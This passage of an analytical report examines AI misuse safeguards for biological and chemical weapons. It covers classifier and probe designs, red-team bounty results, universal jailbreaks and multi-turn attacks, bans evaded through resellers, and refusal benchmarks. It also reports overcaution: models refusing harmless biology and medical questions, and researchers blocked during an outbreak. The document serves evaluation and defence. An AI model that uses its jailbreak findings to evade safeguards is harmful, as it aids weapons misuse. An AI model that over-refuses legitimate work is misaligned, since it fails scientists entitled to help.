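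Rathi and Radford see one advantage in filtering even if models learn to rebuild what was removed. A filtered model would have to reason at length to reach an answer it could otherwise give in a sentence, and that reasoning gives a classifier much more text to check. This could help protect a hosted model, but not a downloaded copy.

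## What do hosted services add to a model's own refusals?

A company that hosts its model can check each conversation as it happens, so someone who gets past the model's refusals still has to get past those checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with CBRN weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial conversations for training the classifiers.

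### A cheap check in front of a strong one

Anthropic's older system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer. The second classifier didn't have access to the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless out of context. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" would be ordinary advice in a conversation about baking a cake, but alarming if the user had asked about a poison. The exchange classifier that replaced this system checks the answer together with the request as Claude writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

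This made the system harder to defeat but about 50% more expensive to run, because a larger model now had to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by adding a cheaper classifier that screens every conversation first and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Because its flags only trigger this second check, the cheaper classifier can flag many harmless conversations without inconveniencing anyone.

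Suppose the strong check uses 1 unit of compute per conversation. The lighter check uses about a third of that and runs on every conversation, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the strong check. The average is then 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units per conversation, which is 43% of the compute needed to run the strong check on everything. The lighter check accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or 77%, so a more efficient strong check would save rather little, and most of any further saving would have to come from the lighter one.

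The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier it replaced. Most of the saving came from Anthropic rebuilding the strong check on a newer model, which cut compute threefold by itself.

The cost of a classifier affects safety because a company has to pay to run it on every conversation, including the vast majority that are harmless. If the classifier is expensive, the company has a reason to check only some conversations, as Anthropic did at first with its nuclear classifier.

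### Reading the model's internal signals

As a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means, and even a very simple formula can extract some of it. Researchers call such a formula a linear probe. Anthropic's probe estimates the probability p that a conversation is harmful:

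p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ (psi) is the list of activations at one point in the conversation, W is a list of weights learned in training, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant. The sigmoid function, σ, turns that total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −3 becomes about 5%. The probe repeats the calculation at every token, so its estimate changes as Claude writes.

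The probe adds very little computation because Claude has to calculate the activations anyway. For a publicly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a small separate model as a classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's final system, the probe replaces the smaller classifier and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger one. If we ignore the probe's own computation, the average computation falls from 43% to 5.5% of what running the stronger classifier on all traffic would take. This reduction by a factor of about eight matches the saving Anthropic reports.

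If a probe acted on each token separately, one odd word could easily stop a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore averages the totals over 16 tokens during training and uses a similar running average when the model is in use. If 15 tokens each have a total of −3 and one has a total of 5, that one token by itself gives a 99% probability of harm. The average of all 16 is −2.5, which gives about 8%.

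Training the probe was also difficult because each example has a single label for the whole conversation, although a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If two conversations share the same opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for that opening towards 50%. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where this estimate is highest, so the probe can rate the opening harmless without a penalty. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, fewer attacks succeeded with this method and the averaging together than with either one alone.

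When the probe passes a conversation on, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the strong classifier 45%. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback because most of the people the safeguard wrongly flags are scientists.

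OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts conversations by topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2025 documents, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a stronger one examines those that are. Sorting by topic is easier than recognising an attack, so the first classifier can be simple. But harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, then also go to the second classifier, which takes more computing to run.

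### What happened when people attacked the system

Anthropic tested each design by paying outsiders to defeat it, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. The testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions about CBRN weapons. A language model graded the answers against a checklist based on answers from an unguarded version of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious failure when one method gets more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the unguarded version's score.

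This is a much better measure than a refusal rate, because it includes an unguarded version and counts useful answers. The halfway mark is arbitrary, though. An answer with 40% of the points could include the one that matters while an answer with 60% omits it.

| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts | Methods that answered all eight questions | Running cost (old design = 100) |
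|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the paid programme | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None | 3.5 |

The final system's failure rate is about a quarter of the old one's, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the final system were as weak as the old one, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for an improvement, because it treats the attempts as independent, while one person may make thousands of attempts to perfect a single method.

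The rounds also differed in other ways. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two designs, changed the rewards, and used the classifiers to guard different Claude models. Later testers also received sample questions and the marking checklists, which should have made the newer designs look worse. So there is reasonable evidence that the rebuilt systems are stronger, though the exact ratios don't mean much. There is much better evidence that they cost less to run.

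The time it takes to find a working method is a better measure of protection than failures per attempt, because an attacker needs only one such method and can then reuse it. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four methods that fully defeated the old design, and 100 hours on the only one that fully defeated the exchange classifier. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final system and found no universal jailbreak that met the standard on all eight questions. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find.

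The 1,736 hours of testing offer limited reassurance, because a long search by one group mostly shows what that group can do. The paid testers also found no way to get answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier system, but more expert testers outside the programme found one, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AISI reported an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

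Getting past the classifiers may also make the answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two methods of the kind that had worked against the old design. A novice who got through would receive much less accurate answers, probably without knowing it. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some methods reduce accuracy less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce it even less.

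These classifiers are probably a serious obstacle for someone with little skill and only a few evenings to spend, but the published tests don't establish that they are one for a well-funded team. The tests also don't isolate what the classifiers add to Claude's own refusals, because all four rounds were run with some version of the classifiers on. A round with the same questions and rewards but no classifiers would have allowed that comparison.

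Even a well-trained classifier depends on the rest of the service. Anthropic found in testing that ordinary software faults could let harmful answers through, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is itself a security requirement. Testing the classifier in isolation would miss such faults.

### How much harmless traffic gets blocked

Anthropic tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The version the company had described in 2025 flagged 0.38%.

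The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's improvement. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073% of traffic in these tests, so the new design flags about a third less on a like-for-like basis. The two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more flags in return for a system that needs much less computing power and is perhaps stronger.

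These figures count correct flags along with mistaken ones, so none of them is a rate of false refusals. Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so most of the 500 are probably mistakes. Even so, 500 in a million is a small burden if the system prevents serious harm.

Blocking a whole subject can stop far more harmless questions. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company thought the model could give a malicious user significant help and didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate harmless biology questions from dangerous ones. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

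Anthropic then rewrote the constitution in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85% cut in blocked biology requests in August. As a safety margin, the company still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but look too much like dangerous ones. It also blocks professional research in fields such as molecular design, and accepts that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for drug development.

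Passing blocked requests to a weaker Claude model is kinder to users than refusing them, but it limits how much the safeguard can reduce the risk. In the earlier notation, G, the chance of success with the guarded model, can't fall below the chance of success with the weaker model. Each time Anthropic upgrades the weaker model, blocked users get more help. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it was the newer Opus 5. The weaker model therefore needs its own test of how much it could help someone build a weapon.

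### Checking people as well as prompts

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus, and the wording alone may not show which one is asking. Companies can try to tell them apart by finding out who the user is.

Anthropic does this by offering Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has approved. This arrangement has gradually become more useful to biologists. At the June launch, Mythos 5 was for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Life scientists can now apply through a separate verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes that programme, which the company developed with the US government. Members get safeguards meant for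 professional life-science research, but restrictions on other subjects remain.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI reviews each applicant's research governance and its biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

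Vetting lets a company set a strict classifier for the public while still giving some scientists access to the full model. It also reduces the number of people with that access, which makes them easier to monitor. But an identity check establishes where someone works, not what they intend. A scientist in a government weapons programme may have a reputable employer, a well-equipped laboratory and many publications. An honest institution can also employ one dishonest person or have its passwords stolen. And a small company or a university in a poor country may find it hard to satisfy the checks, even if its work is harmless.

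Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Anthropic is well placed to measure what the public safeguards withhold. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. This gap is only 0.7 points, so the safeguards apparently hinder ordinary science very little. On protein design, where the safeguards should matter much more, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos but no score for Fable. Scores for both models on that kind of work would be much better evidence of the safeguards' effect than the pair it published.

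Monitoring requires records, and the rules for keeping them now have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps conversations with Mythos 5.2 for 30 days by default. In September, it relaxed its original rule for Fable by letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until a new system was ready. That system stores conversations on the customer's own infrastructure and monitors them automatically there. Anthropic says the customer is responsible for any human review by default. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this arrangement, but it works poorly if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer is then reviewing its own conduct.

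### Five cases of possible misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a rare account of what these layers do in practice. It describes many cases of hacking and fraud, as well as five in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, describes the people as working scientists, and does not assert that they intended harm.

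Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, makes a claim that Anthropic did not make, although the article quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) more accurately describes the cases as potential misuse.

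In one case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. The platform then used other companies' more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and got editorial help from Claude on documents from the same research.

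In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

The classifiers stopped much less in the other three cases. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research, including the experimental design, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker, though Anthropic notes that the same understanding could help someone make one stronger. In the last two cases, researchers were designing molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier blocked little of their work, which Anthropic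 says was by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were specialists working on new compounds.

### Success or gap?

Anthropic presents all this as a success for the classifiers in the areas they cover, which seems fair for the first two cases. One set of requests got no answer, and in the other case the researcher had to use a much weaker model. These are real reductions in what skilled users could obtain, which the tests with paid volunteers could not show.

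The bans look less effective, and they fall well short of the promise to find and remove the user. The operator came back with new identities, and a ban that lasts a few days is only an inconvenience to a platform with dozens of customers. Bans can still be useful if each return takes time and money, or if the company learns from the investigation what to look for.

Detection also came too late to prevent some of the help. The weeks of messages about the pandemic virus show a clear gap in monitoring, though the damage was probably small. The grant application is harder to guard against through monitoring, because an hour is very little time to notice a pattern, investigate it and close an account. If one session gives users most of what they need, only a check that runs during the conversation can help.

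In the two cases about molecules, Anthropic said it closed the accounts because the users were in countries it doesn't serve. The same research from a permitted country might have continued, and perhaps should have, since the intent is unknown. These bans enforced a rule about location, so they're weak evidence that the company can recognise dangerous biology.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit, so the total is not a count of attempts to build weapons. It also includes only the efforts that investigators managed to link to those institutions. The report does not show whether the five troubling cases were nearly all there were or a small fraction.

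A list of caught users shows that a company can detect misuse, but not how often it does. The company can estimate that rate by planting test accounts. If staff secretly ran 20 accounts that imitated this kind of research, and investigators who didn't know about them found 15, the rough detection rate would be 75%. The company would also learn how long each discovery took. The blind test of the nuclear classifier was a small step in this direction.

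The five cases mostly test older defences, since none involved a Fable or Mythos model. One, the hour-long grant application, did involve Opus 5, which answers when Fable's classifier blocks a biology question. That case gives some idea of how much expert help remains available after a block, at least when a request doesn't trigger Opus 5's own classifier.

Anthropic concludes that filters can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it was setting up such a programme at the time, and outsiders can't check the cases while the details remain secret. The argument is still persuasive for the two cases about molecules, because the requests contained little information that the classifier could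 use.

Vetted access would not solve the reseller problem, however. In two of the five cases, people reached Claude through someone else's accounts, and an identity check applies only to the person who opens the account. A trusted laboratory could also lend its access to a colleague abroad. But the company could at least look closely at unusual activity in each of a few hundred approved organisations, which it can't do for the millions of people who use the public model.

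## Which tests tell a working safeguard from a symbolic one?

The most common way to test a safeguard is to put a set of harmful questions to the model directly and count the refusals. This takes little effort, a computer can mark most of the answers, and the result is a single percentage that is easy to announce, like Meta's 98%. It is also the weakest test in general use, because it shows how a model responds to people who don't try to get round its safeguards, and someone serious about building a weapon probably will try. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under a simple attack.

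### What a refusal rate depends on

A refusal rate depends heavily on the questions, even when it is used only to describe ordinary behaviour. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on questions about designing proteins by computer. *BioTIER* (SecureBio's Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on a wider range of biology. Specialists wrote BioTIER's 542 questions, of which a model open to the public should refuse 398 and answer the other 144.

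Both teams tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In Weidener and colleagues' test, it was the strictest model and refused 91.5% of the harmless questions. In Marshall and colleagues' test, it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The questions covered different subjects, and the routes through which the teams accessed the model may have had different filters. A refusal rate depends on the model, the questions and the access route, so a company that reports only the rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

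Refusal rates can also depend on the short standing instruction that companies building on a model usually give it, for example to act as a research assistant. Weidener and colleagues tried several wordings of this instruction with five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87.

Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism separately counted answers that opened with a refusal but then complied, which CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls "hedged compliance". Weidener and colleagues allowed for answers between refusal and compliance, such as partial answers that do the task but omit important parts. In their main test, direct and indirect refusals made up 30% of responses. Counting partial answers and non-answers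 as refusals too would raise the figure to 47% but hardly change the models' ranking.

Testing a model on single prompts also shows little about how it will behave in a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 hosted models on single harmful prompts and on exchanges in which the attacker could reply to a refusal. They work for Cisco, which sells products for securing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts but on 24.68% of the attacks in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in conversation, failing on 7.89% of the attacks compared with about 34% of the single prompts. The two sets seem to have contained different requests, so persistence doesn't fully explain the gaps, but a good result on one set was clearly a poor guide to the other.

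Conley and Chang's May study tested models without their outer filters on all kinds of harm, including profanity and violence. For most subjects it had only about five conversational attacks per model, too few to compare models on weapons. In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%. This matches the highest figure in the May study, but that figure covered every kind of harm and was for a different model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the figure was 43%.

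Counting refusals is still useful, because a failure is more informative than a pass. Weidener and colleagues included 15 openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused them about 1% of the time, which is enough to show, without expert testing, that those refusals would not stop a determined attacker.

### Five steps for judging a safeguard

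AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a fuller, five-step procedure. The steps would suit almost any safety measure, so keeping small children out of deep water at a public swimming pool can serve as an example.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a general promise into a claim that a test could disprove, and names the people it has in mind. "Children should be safe here" becomes "no child under eight can reach the deep pool alone during opening hours". This covers a curious six-year-old but not a teenager who climbs the fence at night.
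2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop a user getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep the user out of it altogether, and some keep the others working. The pool has a lifeguard at the deep end, a gate that only an adult can open, and a weekly check of the latch.
3. **Gather evidence.** The manager invites several families and asks the children to reach the deep pool however they can, with staff standing by. An outside inspector watches, since AISI wants third parties to collect or review some of the evidence. Counting the children who stop when a lifeguard says "no" would be the equivalent of a refusal rate.
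4. **Plan regular retesting.** Latches wear out, and children tell one another about the loose panel in the fence. The manager therefore repeats the trial every spring. A developer has to do the same because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
5. **Decide whether it is enough.** If one child in forty got through the gate and the lifeguard stopped her at once, the manager has to say whether this meets the requirement, and why. AISI asks developers for a written justification of this kind, which outsiders can criticise.

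The order matters because a developer that tests before stating its requirement can always find one that the results satisfy. AISI doesn't set a pass mark, so two companies could follow all five steps, get the same results and reach opposite decisions.

A safeguard's stated requirements can specify what content it should block without specifying whom it should stop. According to Anthropic's help page, the filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are meant to prevent "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" that could pose catastrophic risks, but not to block general scientific discussion, teaching material or commonly available information. A tester can therefore conclude that answering a textbook question is not a failure. However, the page doesn't specify whether the filters should stop a student, a trained chemist or a state laboratory, or for how long, and a tester would need to know that before judging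 whether they work.

### Measuring effort

Testers keep finding ways through safeguards, so how hard they had to work is more informative than whether they succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute times its experts as they look for a universal jailbreak. It published results on biological misuse for two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because the tester could use a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

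That is a large difference, but it rests on only two timings. If the two systems were equally strong and finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success in every minute, one search would still last at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation here because a known weakness worked on one system, while the other required a new one. Even so, the factor of 40 is better treated as a sign that one system was much harder to jailbreak than as a precise measure of how much harder.

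The hours also measure experts' work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, which seems right, though nobody has published a rate for converting expert hours to novice hours. Seven hours is less than a full day's work for one specialist, so it would hardly delay a group that can hire one.

A long search is also evidence only of how hard a system is to break now. If the new method for breaking the second system became public and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes there too.

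AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In the 40-fold comparison, the testers measured how reliably each model complied with requests it should have refused. A model can fail such a test by giving a wrong answer that helps no one, and some ways of defeating Anthropic's classifiers did make Claude much less accurate. Marshall and colleagues similarly warn that their own results are an upper limit on access to information and not a measure of uplift.

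The UK AI Security Institute found large differences between companies' safeguards, even among very recent systems. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours to break. Its testers also often found safeguards much easier to defeat for other kinds of misuse than for biology, partly because some companies have built monitoring programs only for biology. If a company quotes its best figure for the effort needed to break its safeguards, that figure is therefore probably for biology, and protection against other misuse, such as chemical weapons, may be weaker.

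AISI found almost no link between how capable a model is and how hard it is to misuse. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks that people had devised in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure might be different for weapons. AISI thinks protection depends mainly on how much work the company puts into it. If so, a tester can infer little about a new model's safeguards from how capable it is.

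### Gaps that an average conceals

An attacker doesn't choose questions at random, so even a very high average refusal rate can be misleading. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 dangerous questions, more than any other model, and let through about 14. If those 14 were scattered across many subjects, an attacker would get a few unconnected fragments.

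For the four strictest models, all versions of Claude, between 42% and 45% of the questions they answered but should have refused concerned a single subject, which SecureBio keeps secret. The worst of the four answered 83% of the questions on that subject, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. The overall score doesn't show this concentration, so a company that looked only at the average might spend its time improving the safeguard in subjects where it already works.

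Developers may also not consider the subject dangerous. The specialists who sorted the questions had to agree on each one, but Marshall and colleagues accept that such classifications involve judgement. Either SecureBio is right and nearly the whole industry has missed a danger, or the developers are right and the strictest models are slightly better than their scores suggest. In both cases, someone at each company should be able to say whether the omission was deliberate.

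A list of subjects also can't show what it leaves out. The NNSA's nuclear risk indicators had the same problem, where one body supplied both the warning signs and the test. Testers can reduce the problem by having separate groups write the requirement and the questions. Marshall and colleagues also kept some questions back in case developers train their models on the rest. Neither step would catch a danger that all the experts had overlooked.

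### False refusals as a test

A model that declines every request is perfectly safe by most of the measures above, because its refusal rate is 100%, it has no gaps, and an attacker can extract nothing from it. It is also useless, so a test of a safeguard needs harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

Weidener and colleagues wrote their questions in sets of three to make this comparison fair. Each set describes the same kind of protein-design task but changes the protein, from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a closely regulated organism. They call the last kind "dual-use" because the same work could serve a medical or a harmful purpose. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the likely reason is the protein's perceived danger, not the task.

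They then calculated Youden's J, a score that doctors use to judge diagnostic tests:

J = share of dual-use questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it refuses all the dual-use questions and none of the harmless ones. The table also gives the results for the 15 openly harmful requests, which don't count towards J.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Dual-use questions refused | J | Openly harmful requests refused |
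|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but could barely tell the questions apart. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals and first for J. Judging safety by refusal rate would put these two models in the wrong order.

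Claude also became stricter on this test without getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless questions as Opus 4.5, which had already refused all the dual-use ones, as Opus 4.7 did. The extra strictness may have helped elsewhere, for instance against disguised requests, which Weidener and colleagues didn't include. A company whose model refuses more harmless questions should be able to show what benefit the added strictness brings.

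J has its own weakness, which is that it counts refusals of dual-use questions. These questions come with a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of them and scored only 0.13, yet it refused 96% of the openly harmful requests and very few harmless ones. If the formula uses the openly harmful requests instead of the dual-use questions, Gemini's score rises to 0.92, and Grok's rises from 0.79 to 0.97. The change is large, but fifteen openly harmful requests are too few to settle the matter. Whether Gemini did well depends on whether a public model should help with research on dangerous proteins, and a developer has to decide that when it states its requirement.

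Marshall and colleagues found false refusals to be less common, perhaps because they asked about a wider range of biology. Most of their 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly the Claude models with the strongest safeguards. Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at refusing dangerous questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its false refusals were mostly on questions about risky subjects and seldom on ordinary biology. That makes the fault less serious, but it still affects people who study infectious diseases.

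Harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones when the wording gives no clue. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) includes 61 routine laboratory tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, whose writers avoided obvious warning words. In one published pair, both tasks involve help with the same common laboratory practice. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

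Models that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. This suggests that most systems were reacting to technical vocabulary rather than to danger. The filter around the model was often responsible. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports in its account of the results, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, that a filter stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4% after reasoning about them. Developers can use this kind of breakdown to see whether the filter or the model needs work.

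In a later test, LatchBio reported that Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% both at refusing the hazards and at answering the routine tasks. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model's own judgement. The standard is low, since a model that refused half of all requests at random would score about 50% on each. The result is therefore better evidence that the problem is difficult than that Grok has become good at it.

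False refusals also affect people who don't work in laboratories. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model declined to answer medical licensing exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, and to diagnose rare diseases from lists of symptoms. The study contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both can be true, because most sessions don't involve medicine. The researchers couldn't tell from outside whether the refusals came from Anthropic's biology classifier or from a safeguard the company hadn't described.

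The classifier is the more likely cause because Fable 5 launched with a near-total block on biology questions. Anthropic meant its August update to help with this kind of use, such as interpreting test results and understanding symptoms. It published the 85% fall in blocked biology requests but no matching figure for harmful ones, saying only that the new classifier would still generally catch them. The 85% fall alone doesn't show whether the safeguard has become more precise or merely weaker.

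Refusing legitimate users can do the most harm when their work is urgent. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a disease outbreak. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a developer can't treat every extra refusal as a gain in safety, because some of the people refused are trying to prevent the same harm as the safeguard.

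### Whether the result still holds

Hosted models change after release, often without a new name, so test results can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the original tests, using the same questions and marking. Claude Opus 4.8 was almost unchanged, refusing 95% of dangerous questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20 by 12.

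Gemini's improvement is also encouraging because its rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% while its answers to harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. Almost all of its refusals now came from a filter around the model, which had produced none before. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is evidently not fixed, at least for a company that starts from a low level.

Retesting should also include old attacks, because developers don't always fix known weaknesses. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request. But a public jailbreak for the company's previous model worked on the new one without changes, and attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98% of the time. A developer could have discovered this in an afternoon by trying published attacks before release.

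### What each test can and cannot establish

All these tests are easier to interpret alongside an unguarded version of the model, provided that version is as capable as the original. CTC Sentinel notes that removing a finished model's refusals can make it perform worse in general. In the earlier notation, a copy damaged this way gives too low a value for U, the chance of success with the unguarded model. The developer might then conclude that the model could give little dangerous help, or that a safeguard was blocking less of it than it really was. A version from before refusal training, such as the one Anthropic keeps for its own tests, should be a more reliable comparison.

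A developer could pass any one of the tests in the table with a symbolic safeguard. Passing several at once on the same version of the model is much harder, because a trick that passes one test tends to fail another. Refusing everything gives a perfect refusal rate but a very high rate of false refusals, and having no safeguard does the reverse. Training a model to recognise a fixed list of questions improves its coverage score but doesn't help against a skilled tester who has a week to work on it.

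| Test | What a pass shows | What it cannot show | How a symbolic safeguard could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an unguarded version | The safeguard withholds answers that the model could otherwise give | Whether those answers would help a real person, or whether an attacker could still get them | The developer tests only information that any search engine would supply |
| Direct refusal | The model declines blunt requests | How it responds to anyone who tries to get round the refusal | The developer trains the model to recognise blunt wording |
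| Effort to defeat | Testers of a stated skill needed at least a stated time | How long a different attacker would take, or how useful the answers would be | The developer hires inexperienced testers, stops them early, or guards a model that has nothing dangerous to give |
| Survival under alteration | The protection outlasts a stated amount of retraining | Whether it outlasts more training, or training of another kind | The developer tries only the alterations that the defence was built to resist |
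| Coverage | The safeguard works in every subject on the list | Whether the list is complete | The developer draws up the list from subjects that the filter already handles |
| False refusals | Legitimate users get answers | Whether harmful requests fail | The developer removes the safeguard, which gives a perfect score |
| Upkeep | The safeguard still performs as it did in the last test | Whether the earlier result was good enough, or whether new attacks work | The developer repeats old questions after repairing each one individually |

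## How can test results be turned into an estimate of risk?

A red team might report that it needed 30 hours to get past a model's safeguards. The company can't decide from that figure alone whether to release the model, because 30 hours could be enough to make most would-be attackers give up or could be a small delay in a project that takes a year.

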